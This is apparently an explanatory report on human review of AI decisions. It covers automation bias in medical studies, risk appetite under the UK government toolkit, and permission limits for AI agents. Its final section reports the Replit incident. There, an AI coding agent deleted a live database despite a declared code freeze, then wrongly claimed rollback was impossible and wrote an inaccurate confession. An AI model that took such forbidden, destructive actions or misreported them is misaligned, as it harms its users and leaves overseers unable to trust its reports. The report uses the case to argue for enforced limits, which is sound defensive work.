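The 20% margin is a risk tolerance, and a hospital's directors could set one the same way. They would state how many additional missed cancers they could accept to free nearly half of their radiologists' reading time, and what result would make them stop.

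MASAI tested one AI product in one country's programme. It did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Larger studies elsewhere also found higher detection rates with AI, although they did not assign women at random. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell.

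The Swedish trial doesn't prove that radiologists were good at correcting the software. It compared radiologists with AI against radiologists without it, and the software could have produced much of the gain by itself. Still, the task suits human review, because the software marks a spot and a radiologist can look at it in seconds. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI helps more in reading images than in diagnosing from a written case, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

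A lender could copy the Swedish allocation of readers by having one officer examine ordinary refusals and two examine those where the model is least certain. But if the risk score is wrong, the hardest cases get the least attention. In Sweden, interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) would eventually have exposed that fault. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would also have to send a random sample of ordinary refusals to a second officer.

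### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment Sánchez reviews, measured it most clearly in medicine. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
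|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Senior reviewers would help, but even they got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures in a clinic are probably different, because users would soon stop trusting a system that was wrong 30% of the time, and because the radiologists in the experiment knew that no patient depended on them.

An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In a small study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

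In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. So reviewing a trusted colleague's summary of the AI's output may be no safer than reviewing the output itself.

Explanations, which should help reviewers find flaws in a system's reasoning, do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

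Warnings about specific cases look more promising. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's overall benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

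The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so its results don't show which of them worked. Other models may also detect a planted error more easily than a mistake they would all make. A hospital that used such warnings would have to measure how often the light was green for a wrong answer, because a false green light could make the doctor even less likely to check.

### Judging before seeing the answer

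Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may start from it and look for reasons to agree. The natural countermeasure is to have them record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer.

Radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

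This shows that independent judgments can work well, but not that they work better than showing radiologists the AI's marks, which MASAI did with good results. Other evidence is indirect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified something themselves before seeing AI advice. They switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Those rates are far lower than the radiologists' error rates in the mammogram experiment, but the task was also different. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses more accurately after using a chatbot than before. Since all the students ranked the diagnoses first, the study can't separate the benefit of committing to an answer from the benefit of the chatbot.

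An independent judgment also takes longer than checking the model's answer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. A lender might require one only for large loans and a random tenth of the rest. The lender should record the first judgment so that officers cannot quietly revise it, and let them change their minds afterwards if they give a reason. The lender can then see whether an officer abandons a correct judgment as soon as the model's answer differs.

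### Rare errors and planted test cases

In the experiments with doctors, between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong. A system in everyday use may err in one case in a hundred or fewer, and people tend to miss things more often when they are rare. Reviewers also learn from experience that checking seldom finds an error. The experiments might therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in everyday use, although a more accurate system also leaves fewer errors to miss.

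*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how a reputation for accuracy can reduce checking. The experiment used language models in place of human reviewers, so it is only suggestive about people. When told correctly that 30% of drafts contained an error, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews. When told falsely that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers who looked up the relevant line always corrected the figure. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of later repairs, assuming, as the experiment did, that each escaped error takes ten hours to fix.

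An employer that tells reviewers "this model is 97% accurate" should be sure that the figure applies to the cases they review, because a supplier's benchmark may consist of much easier cases.

Planting known errors among the real cases counters both the rarity of errors and reviewers' complacency. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 recommendations a day and 1 in 500 is wrong, so she sees an average of one error every ten working days. If the software adds one test case with a known error each day, she sees eleven in the same period, for 2% more work. The software must withdraw each test case before it can affect a customer.

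Test cases also measure the catch rate, which ordinary records cannot do because they omit the errors that everyone missed. If a reviewer catches 20 of 40 test cases over two months, her true rate is probably between about 35% and 65%. That range is too wide to judge one person, but a team of ten would produce 400 results, which would narrow the margin to about 5 points either way.

The main weakness of planted test cases is that people who invent errors tend to invent obvious ones, and *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted defects can overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Organisations can reduce this problem by reusing real errors found through appeals or blind reassessments. The evidence that test cases keep reviewers alert is weaker than the case for using them to measure detection.

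### Time, and what a faster review is worth

A reviewer who has 1.2 seconds per case, like the doctors at Cigna, cannot check anything. It is harder to say how much a second minute or a tenth minute improves accuracy, because the Pakistani trial and the CV experiment each gave all participants the same time limit.

People defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so making verification quicker should help. A lender's software could, for example, open the payslip at the line the model relied on. But quicker checks are not always more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested displays of the steps that an AI agent had taken. With the usual long display, people missed small but important errors. With a new design that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people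 found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. A survey of those users' confidence would therefore have overstated the benefit of the new design.

MASAI is better evidence on managing time. The programme removed the second reading where the risk was low, rather than speeding up every reading. An insurer with a backlog does much the same when it approves low-risk requests without review.

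Reviewers may also lose skill if they always work with AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Sánchez reports that, in procedures without AI, the doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it weakens prior review gradually, and the organisation will not notice as long as the AI is working. Sánchez proposes evaluating regular checks of how clinicians perform unaided. The invented lender's blind reassessments would serve this purpose if every officer took a turn.

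### When the AI does better alone

If the model is more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer may do more harm than good. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors corrects 15 decisions. If she also wrongly overrules 2% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19 errors, leaving 54 wrong decisions instead of 50.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a US trial in which fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, half with GPT-4 and half without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access to it evidently failed to use much of what it could offer, perhaps because they asked poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, though the trial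 did not test these explanations.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern when they pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combinations tended to outperform the people alone when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people can tell when to trust a tool only in areas where they know more than it does.

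Screening again provides the strongest practical case for using AI without human review. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%. That met the study's standard for being no worse. Regulators have also had evidence from a 900-person trial of fully automatic screening for diabetic eye disease. The system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, with no specialist checking its results at the time.

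The case for removing the reviewer is good where the task is narrow, the right answer eventually becomes known and the organisation has compared the person, the AI and both together on its own cases. It is much weaker for open-ended decisions. Goh and colleagues' trial used only six written cases, with the facts already collected. In a real consultation, a patient may leave out the symptom that matters, so someone has to ask about it. Organisations also need review to meet legal duties and to keep someone accountable, and a more accurate model does not remove those needs.

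Organisations also have a record of overestimating their systems. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been responding to its alerts for individual patients without exposing the problem.

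### Ben Green's alternative to individual overseers

Ben Green, a US scholar of government algorithms, thinks such failures are a reason to stop relying on individual reviewers. In a 2019 experiment, he and Yiling Chen gave participants the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not make participants' decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened racial disparities.

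In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green draws on a survey of 41 policies to argue that people cannot do the oversight asked of them, and that requiring it legitimises faulty algorithms. Under such a policy, an agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision.

Green's alternative has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it won approval.

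MASAI suggests that his claim about human ability is too strong as a general rule, but it supports his method, because the Swedish researchers tested the combination before recommending it. The results from hiring and lending fit his argument better. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend moving from individual oversight to a system that monitors outcomes, reviews overrides and gives reviewers data on their own performance.

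Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), he proposes designing oversight on the assumption that they will sometimes fail, much as democracies limit and check the people who hold power. That would mean keeping the reviewer and adding a second person to check their work, which costs more than using either alone and works only if the second person doesn't defer to the first.

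Green's second stage, which requires public approval, may be reasonable for an algorithm that affects who goes to jail. But it would be slow for every small tool that an agency buys, and a private lender has no electorate to ask. Evidence about averages also cannot replace a hearing for one person whose case is unusual.

A lender could still adopt the first stage on its own. Before switching on a credit model, it could have officers decide 400 past applications, half with the model's recommendation and half without, and include 40 recommendations it knows to be wrong. If the officers accepted 30 of those 40, the directors would know, before the model was used on a real applicant, that they did not have the safeguard described in their statement.

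## Telling staff what the appetite is: the UK government's toolkit

A review that catches most errors still won't protect people if employees don't know which cases to send to it. The UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) on 8 September for public bodies that design, buy or run AI products. It contains guidance, questions that help a team find risks, a workbook for recording them and a monitoring dashboard. The guidance covers setting an appetite for AI risk and comparing each project with it, but has little on how to explain that appetite to other staff.

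### Who sets the appetite

Under the toolkit, senior leaders set the appetite and tolerance for AI risk. Ideally they align it with the department's wider risk appetite, and the departmental board signs it off. If the whole organisation cannot share one appetite, a wider group of teams should at least share one so that their approach is consistent. The government considers this definition of appetite to be the hardest part of any risk toolkit.

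An AI governance officer then puts the AI policies and processes into practice and oversees them. Ideally the officer also leads the AI risk management team, which includes engineers, data specialists, lawyers, security staff, experts in the service and people who will use the system. One person may hold several of these roles, which helps a small department. But an officer who also has to deliver the project will find it hard to report that it is too risky, so a department should keep those two jobs separate.

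### From averse to eager

The toolkit has the same five appetite levels as the Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021). The government deleted that note on 29 July 2026 because it was out of date, according to the update history of HM Treasury's *Orange Book*, the government's general guide to risk management. The toolkit came out six weeks later.

| Level | General meaning in the 2021 note |
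|---|---|
| Averse | Avoid risk and uncertainty; do only what carries virtually no inherent risk |
| Minimal | Prefer very safe options, even if they bring little benefit |
| Cautious | Prefer safe options, but accept some risk for a significant benefit if the organisation can largely control it |
| Open | Consider every option and choose the one most likely to succeed with an acceptable benefit |
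| Eager | Innovate and pursue the greatest benefit, even at a very high residual risk |

The Government Finance Function also distinguished the level of risk an organisation aims to take (its optimal position) from the level it is willing to take (its tolerable position). A department might aim to be cautious but tolerate an open position while it clears a backlog.

A department can choose a different level for each kind of risk. The toolkit has nine categories, including fairness, security and financial risk. To see what a level means in practice, take an invented benefits agency that receives 12,000 claims a month and wants software to help process them. At the minimal level for fairness, the agency accepts only projects that are essential, have a low chance of affecting anyone's rights and include significant safeguards, such as a human in the loop. At the open level, it accepts projects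 that could affect people's rights if the benefits outweigh the risks and it has appropriate controls. The agency might interpret the two levels like this:

| | Minimal | Open |
|---|---|---|
| May the project go ahead? | Only if the agency cannot process its claims without it | Yes, if the benefits outweigh the risks |
| What does the software do? | Sorts documents and finds missing ones | Grants simple claims and recommends an outcome for the rest |
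| Who grants a claim? | A caseworker | The software for simple claims, with later review of a sample; a caseworker for the rest |
| Who refuses, cuts or stops a payment? | A caseworker, without a recommendation | A caseworker, with a recommendation |
| What do claimants gain? | Fewer requests for papers they have already sent | Money several days sooner for most |

Another agency could interpret the same levels differently. When the risk is to fairness, "minimal" allows a "low chance" of any repercussion, and "cautious" allows "little chance" of a significant one. Two managers could easily disagree about which level applies to their project.

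Under the toolkit's definitions for contestability, an averse department has no appetite for any AI project whose outcome someone might contest. Taken literally, this would let the department reduce its risk by making appeals harder. Few patients appeal even when an insurer wrongly denies their claim, so a low number of challenges is poor evidence of good decisions. It would be better to measure how many challenged decisions were wrong.

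### Recording and rating a risk

The team writes each risk in the workbook or an existing risk register, and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Multiplying the two gives a risk score of up to 25. The team compares the risk with the appetite and decides whether to avoid it, limit it, transfer some of it to another organisation or accept it. These are some of the toolkit's scales:

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss | Delay for the public |
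|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | Below £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 | 1 to 4 hours |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 | 4 to 8 hours |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million | 8 to 24 hours |
| 5 | Above 80% | Above £1 million | Over 24 hours |

Suppose the benefits agency chooses the open level, and its software recommends an adverse decision in 1,200 cases a month. The team records the risk that "the agency wrongly stops someone's payments because of a bad recommendation". With so many cases, this will almost certainly happen at least once a year, so the likelihood is 5. The claimant will wait more than a day for the money, so the impact is also 5 and the risk score is 25. Human review would not change the score, because even excellent reviewers will miss at least one error a year.

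The team can fix this by putting a number in the description. If the risk is that "more than 24 people a month wrongly lose money", good review might reduce the likelihood from 5 to 2 and the overall score from 25 to 10. The team also needs to look at the likelihood and impact scores separately, because a rare catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance both multiply to 5, but few directors would treat them alike.

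### When to escalate

The toolkit's guidance does not set a score at which a team must escalate a risk, so each department needs its own threshold. The benefits agency might require its team to tell the AI governance officer about any risk that scores at least 10 or has an impact of 5, and to take any risk that scores at least 15 to the directors' risk committee.

*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a draft from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), has a firmer rule. It sorts AI uses into four tiers, from R1 (low risk) to R4 (critical). Benefits triage is one of its examples of R3, and decisions with legal consequences belong in R4. A team with an R3 or R4 project needs approval from its department's assurance board and must notify the AI governance board. However, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement* page labels this material an alpha version still under development.

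The draft's overview labels the tiers "R1 Minimal → R4 Eager", which could suggest that the government is eager to take risks with its most dangerous systems. Elsewhere, CDDO recommends a minimal appetite for legal and fairness risks and an averse one for security.

CDDO also sets minimum accuracy rates, below which a service must pause. For R3 the minimum is 92%, which would allow 960 errors across the agency's 12,000 monthly claims. If all of those errors were among the 1,200 adverse recommendations, 80% of adverse recommendations would be wrong and the software would still meet the minimum. The agency should therefore set a separate minimum for adverse recommendations.

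The Government Finance Function advised departments that decide to exceed their risk appetite to record the reasons and evidence, obtain proper approval and consider extra monitoring. If a risk stays outside the appetite for a long time and nobody is in a hurry to reduce it, the organisation should ask whether its real appetite is higher than the stated one.

### A rule for each role

Most employees will never read the risk appetite statement, so they need to be told the part that applies to their work. The 2021 note recommended simpler terms for organisations new to risk management, and suggested calling the statement a "decision framework". The benefits agency could give staff in each role a rule in everyday language.

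| Role | Rule |
|---|---|
| Caseworker | Read the evidence before you refuse, cut or stop a payment. You may overrule the software without asking anyone. |
| Product manager | Fill in the intake form before you build or buy anything that uses AI. |
| Engineer | Never give the software the power to stop a payment by itself. |
| Support staff | If you cannot see who reviewed a decision, pass the call to the duty manager. |
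| Everyone | Enter claimants' details only into AI tools that the agency has approved for them. |

Employees also need examples. AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement Risk-Based AI Governance Processes* recommends using scenarios or past cases to help teams apply risk levels consistently. The most useful examples are close to the boundary:

- **Allowed:** asking the approved assistant to shorten a letter that a caseworker has written.
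- **Forbidden:** asking it whether a claimant's illness sounds genuine.
- **Ask first:** having it list the dates in a medical report, because a caseworker might refuse the claim on the strength of a date it got wrong.

The intake form sorts projects by materiality. Four questions would be enough to start:

1. Could a wrong output affect someone's money, health, legal position or safety?
2. Can the system send a message, change a record or make a payment before an employee checks it?
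3. Would it take more than a day to undo the harm from an error?
4. Will the system use personal data?

If every answer is no, the product manager's own manager can approve the project the same day. A yes to the first question sends it to the assurance board, and any other yes sends it to the AI governance officer, who has ten working days to reply.

Launching an AI system should need separate approval from building it, because a trial may reveal problems that nobody predicted. CDDO divides a project into a pilot, a managed beta (a trial with a limited number of users), a beta and a live service, and requires new evidence at each stage. Before the live stage, the team must be able to name who can pause the AI and explain how it approves updates to the model. One senior person is accountable for the decision to go live.

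Training can then focus on the rule for the role and the borderline examples. Caseworkers also need the name and phone number of someone who can answer a question while the claimant is on the line, and the name of a deputy for when that person is away.

### Turning one sentence into three instructions

The agency's risk appetite statement includes the sentence, "No adverse decision about a person's benefits takes effect without prior review." Engineers, support staff and product managers each need a different version of it.

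The engineering setting might be:

> The AI system's account can save recommendations but cannot change payments. The payment system rejects any adverse decision that lacks a reviewer's approval for that case. If the review system fails, existing payments continue.

Support staff might receive this instruction:

> When someone calls about a reduced, stopped or refused payment, find the reviewer's name in the case file. If it is there, explain the recorded reason and how to appeal. If it is missing, transfer the call to the duty manager, who must suspend the decision that day. Do not guess the reason or promise a result.

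The product requirement must be more detailed so that a tester can show when the product fails it. It first defines an adverse decision as one that refuses, reduces, suspends or stops a benefit, or demands repayment. This includes closing a claim because the claimant missed a deadline, which a developer might treat as routine administration. A decision takes effect when the payment changes or the agency notifies the claimant, whichever happens first.

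The reviewer's screen opens with the claimant's own statement and the original documents. The recommendation appears below them, and each fact it relies on links to the relevant line of a document. The screen also lists anything the software could not read, such as a blurred doctor's letter. In one case in ten, chosen at random, the recommendation stays hidden until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The screen shows no confidence score unless the agency has checked how often recommendations with similar scores were right.

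The agency plans for 15 minutes per case, or 300 hours a month for 1,200 cases. If each caseworker can spend 100 hours a month on reviews, it needs three caseworkers, plus a fourth to cover leave and difficult files. Reviewers have no countdown and no target number of cases to clear. Locking the approval button for the first two minutes would add little, because a reviewer can wait without reading the case. If any case waits more than three working days, the agency brings in reserve reviewers.

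**The override button.** The "Confirm" and "Change" buttons are the same size, and the software preselects neither. Both require a short reason in the reviewer's own words, but no manager's signature. A third button, "Get help", passes the case to a specialist. Reviewers cannot approve cases in batches. The agency holds each letter until the next morning, so the reviewer can reopen the case before the claimant hears anything.

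**The figures reported.** Each month the product sends these figures to the AI governance officer:

| Figure | Expected | Action if the result is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions with no recorded review | 0 | Suspend those decisions and turn off the software's recommendations the same day |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | At least 60% | Have a second person review every adverse recommendation |
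| Wrong adverse decisions found by blind reassessment | At most 2 in 100 | Ask the directors' risk committee whether to continue |
| Reviews that took less than two minutes | Below 5% | Have a manager reread a sample of them |

If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the caseworkers must catch 60% of the errors, as the invented lender's officers must, to stay within a tolerance of 2 in 100, which here is 24 cases a month. The doctors who checked AI-drafted messages caught a far smaller share, so the agency should test how many errors its caseworkers catch before it launches the product.

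### Do employees know the rules?

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is the largest recent study of the subject. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to the school's *Media and Events* page. Of the workers, 58% intentionally used AI at work, and almost half admitted to using it inappropriately. TechInformed reports that this included breaking company policy by uploading sensitive information to public tools.

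Many employees may have had little guidance. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) reports that 47% had received formal AI training and 57% had concealed how they used AI. People can break a company's rules on confidential data even if it has no AI policy, which may explain how more people could break rules than knew of an AI policy.

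The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% made mistakes in their work because of AI. This is the most worrying result for human review, because a caseworker who is used to accepting AI output unchecked may do the same when reviewing it for the agency.

More recent surveys suggest that the problem has continued, though most come from technology companies that may profit from the concern:

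- A PagerDuty survey found that 66% of office workers used AI tools even where company rules expressly forbade it, according to Channeltrends' *66 % zaměstnanců obchází zákaz AI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that they hid this use.
- A Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees put the share who use AI outside their IT department's control much lower, at between a fifth and a third, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026).
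- In a TrustedTech survey, about 14% of employees used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer had approved them, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026).
- Only 12% of 241 IT professionals were very confident that colleagues who used AI knew the company's policies, and 35% had little or no confidence, according to IT Brew's *More than one-third of IT pros aren’t confident employees know AI policies*. This measures the opinion of IT staff, who may be wrong about their colleagues.

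The surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show whether rule-breaking is rising. But two found that senior people were more willing to take the risk. TrustedTech found that 65% of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31% of other employees. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* reports a survey for the security company BlackFog in which 69% of the most senior executives put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. An organisation that trains only its junior staff will miss many of the people most likely to break the rules.

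### Measuring whether staff understand

The UK government's guide to introducing AI tools, *The People Factor*, covers communication, training and measures of success. According to Marsh, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the Cabinet Office credits its framework with a 180% increase in training completion and a 23% improvement in user confidence for Assist, a government AI tool. But attendance at training is weak evidence of understanding, and people who checked AI agents in the experiment described earlier became more confident without becoming noticeably more accurate. The agency should therefore also test what its employees know.

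An agency could use a scenario test to check whether staff understand its risk appetite, giving each employee ten short cases and asking whether the action is allowed, forbidden or something to ask about first. One case might be, "A claimant's bank statement is in Polish, so you paste it into a free chatbot to translate it." Someone who guessed every answer would get eight or more right about once in 300 attempts, compared with once in 18 if the only answers were yes and no. The results for each question matter as much as the total. If half the caseworkers get the same question wrong, the agency should probably rewrite the rule before it retrains anyone.

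Exception requests show whether people use the process. If the agency's 2,000 employees make no requests in a year, the rules may suit them, but if network records show 300 of them using unapproved chatbots, those 300 are ignoring the process. Thirty requests about the same rule would suggest that the directors set it at the wrong level.

The agency can use override rates to check whether caseworkers understand their authority to overrule the software. It could divide cases at random between two offices. If one office overturns 9% of the software's recommendations and the other 1%, differences between the cases probably don't explain the gap. Staff in the second office may believe they need permission to disagree. Blind reassessment can then show which office makes better decisions.

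### Does the process drive people to unapproved tools?

Forms, scores and boards take time, and employees who can't wait can use a free chatbot on their phones. In the BlackFog survey, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their employer offered no approved tool. Help Net Security reports that employees in the TrustedTech survey kept using unapproved tools because the approved ones did not meet their needs or did not exist. Nearly a third would continue despite a ban and the threat of discipline.

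Delay also directly wastes staff time. If a tool that summarises letters would save 200 caseworkers ten minutes each a day, waiting 60 working days for approval wastes 2,000 hours.

CDDO argues that clear rules make departments faster. In its experience, departments most often fail by deploying nothing, because nobody knows what is good enough. It would let teams use pre-approved designs in the two lower-risk tiers without a separate board review. That is sensible, but its model also draws on an assurance questionnaire of 146 questions. If a team with a harmless tool has to answer most of them, it may decide not to mention the tool. A department can check whether its process is too slow by publishing how long approvals take in each tier.

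Employees do not seem to object to rules themselves. In the Lenovo survey, 70% said stricter policies on how they may use AI would reassure them, according to Help Net Security.

The objection is strongest for everyday tools and weakest for systems that determine whether someone can pay the rent. Few teams could secretly connect new software to a benefits payment system, and a few months' delay before they do so openly is reasonable. But a caseworker can paste a claimant's file into a public chatbot and ask whether to refuse the claim. The agency would have no record of the AI recommendation, and the safeguards on the reviewer's screen would not apply to it. The agency should give caseworkers an approved assistant good enough to replace public chatbots before it bans them.

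## Engineering work: Replit's deleted database and approval rules for agents

The benefits agency's engineers gave its software no power to change payments, so nobody had to trust the software to follow an instruction. A customer of Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software, relied on an instruction alone. In July 2025 the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to proceed without his approval.

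### What the agent deleted

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was trying "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app in everyday language and an AI agent builds it. On the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reports, he found that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

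The warnings did not change what the agent could do. At the time, Replit's apps used one database for both development (trying out changes) and live data, so the agent had direct access to the live records while it worked on the app. SaaStr had not expected this.

The database contained 1,206 records about executives and about 1,200 company profiles. The agent generated a message stating that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

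The agent's explanation of the deletion is no more reliable. It wrote a confession that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing and had destroyed "months of work", although SaaStr had been building the app for nine days. A language model can generate a plausible confession as easily as an excuse, so a team should read the database's logs to find out what happened.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that this "should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

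### What Replit changed

Within days, Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases, starting with new apps, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. It also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a mode that lets customers plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted it would enforce a freeze.

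According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. But if the agent deletes a column from the development database, Replit deletes it from the live one when the customer publishes the app. Before publishing, Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer's approval, so a customer who approves without reading can still lose data. The restriction covers only the production database that Replit manages. Customers who connect an app to a database elsewhere have to check for themselves what the agent can do there.

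### An instruction or a limit

An instruction is part of the text that a model processes, and the model usually follows it. A limit is a setting in another system, such as a database permission that blocks every deletion from the agent's account. Lemkin's eleventh warning added little protection beyond his first, because both relied on the same model to obey. An engineer can tell which of the two a team has by asking whether anything would block the agent if it attempted the forbidden action.

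An engineer can block deletions with a setting, but instructions are still useful for limits that are hard to express that way, such as avoiding changes that will confuse customers.

People can also set limits wrongly. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a service interruption that press reports linked to its AI coding tool, Kiro. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It then made peer review mandatory for production access.

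### Permission levels for a refund agent

Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples wants its refund chatbot to become an agent that sends the money itself. Under the retailer's risk appetite statement, only a trained employee can refuse a refund or approve one above £200, and its engineers have to turn that rule into limits on the agent.

They start by listing everything the agent's account can do, including actions nobody intends it to take, such as deleting order records. They then sort the actions by whether the retailer can undo them and who would be affected. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar scale for grading harm by coding agents. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10.

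| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Who bears a mistake? | Permission level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order or draft a reply | Nothing to undo | Nobody yet | No approval |
| Refund up to £200 to the original card | Sometimes | The retailer | No approval, up to a daily total; staff check a sample later |
| Refund more than £200 and up to £2,000 to the original card | Sometimes | The retailer | One person |
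| Refuse a refund | Yes, if someone notices | The customer | One person |
| Refund more than £2,000, or any sum to a different account | Rarely | The retailer, or a customer whose refund goes to a thief | Two people |
| Delete an order record or change a limit | Perhaps not | Any customer who needs the record | Blocked |

The amount alone would be a poor guide to how many people should approve a refund. A £40 refund to a new bank account needs two people's approval because a thief who has taken over a customer's account would make the same request.

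The payment system enforces these levels and rejects any refund larger than the customer paid. It also has to add up refunds on the same order, or the agent could send £1,900 as ten payments of £190 without anyone approving them.

The daily cap limits how much the retailer can lose from a fault that affects every request. Suppose the agent normally sends about 300 small refunds a day, averaging £25 each, for a total of £7,500, and the engineers set the cap at £15,000. If a fault made the agent send £190 to all 333 people who ask on an average day, the retailer would lose about £63,000 without the cap and at most £15,000 with it. The cap might also stop legitimate refunds on a busy day after Christmas, so two managers together can raise it until midnight.

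### Keeping test and production apart

While the engineers are building the agent, it should work on a copy of the shop with invented customers and a payment service that sends no money. It should not have the password to the real payment account. The engineers should also check that the test shop is separate from the live one, since SaaStr found out that its own environments were not separate only after the data was gone. They can, for example, create an order in the test shop and see whether it appears in the live one.

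For refunds at the two-person level, each approver should read the customer's request before seeing the other's decision. Two approvers who each catch half of the errors independently will together catch three quarters, but if the second trusts the first, they catch only half and take twice the staff time. The two partners at the Illinois law firm made much the same mistake with their citations.

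The retailer logs who approved each refund, when, what they saw and exactly what they approved. An approval covers one payment of one amount to one account. If the agent changes any of these, it needs a new approval. The agent's account can add entries to the log but cannot edit or delete them.

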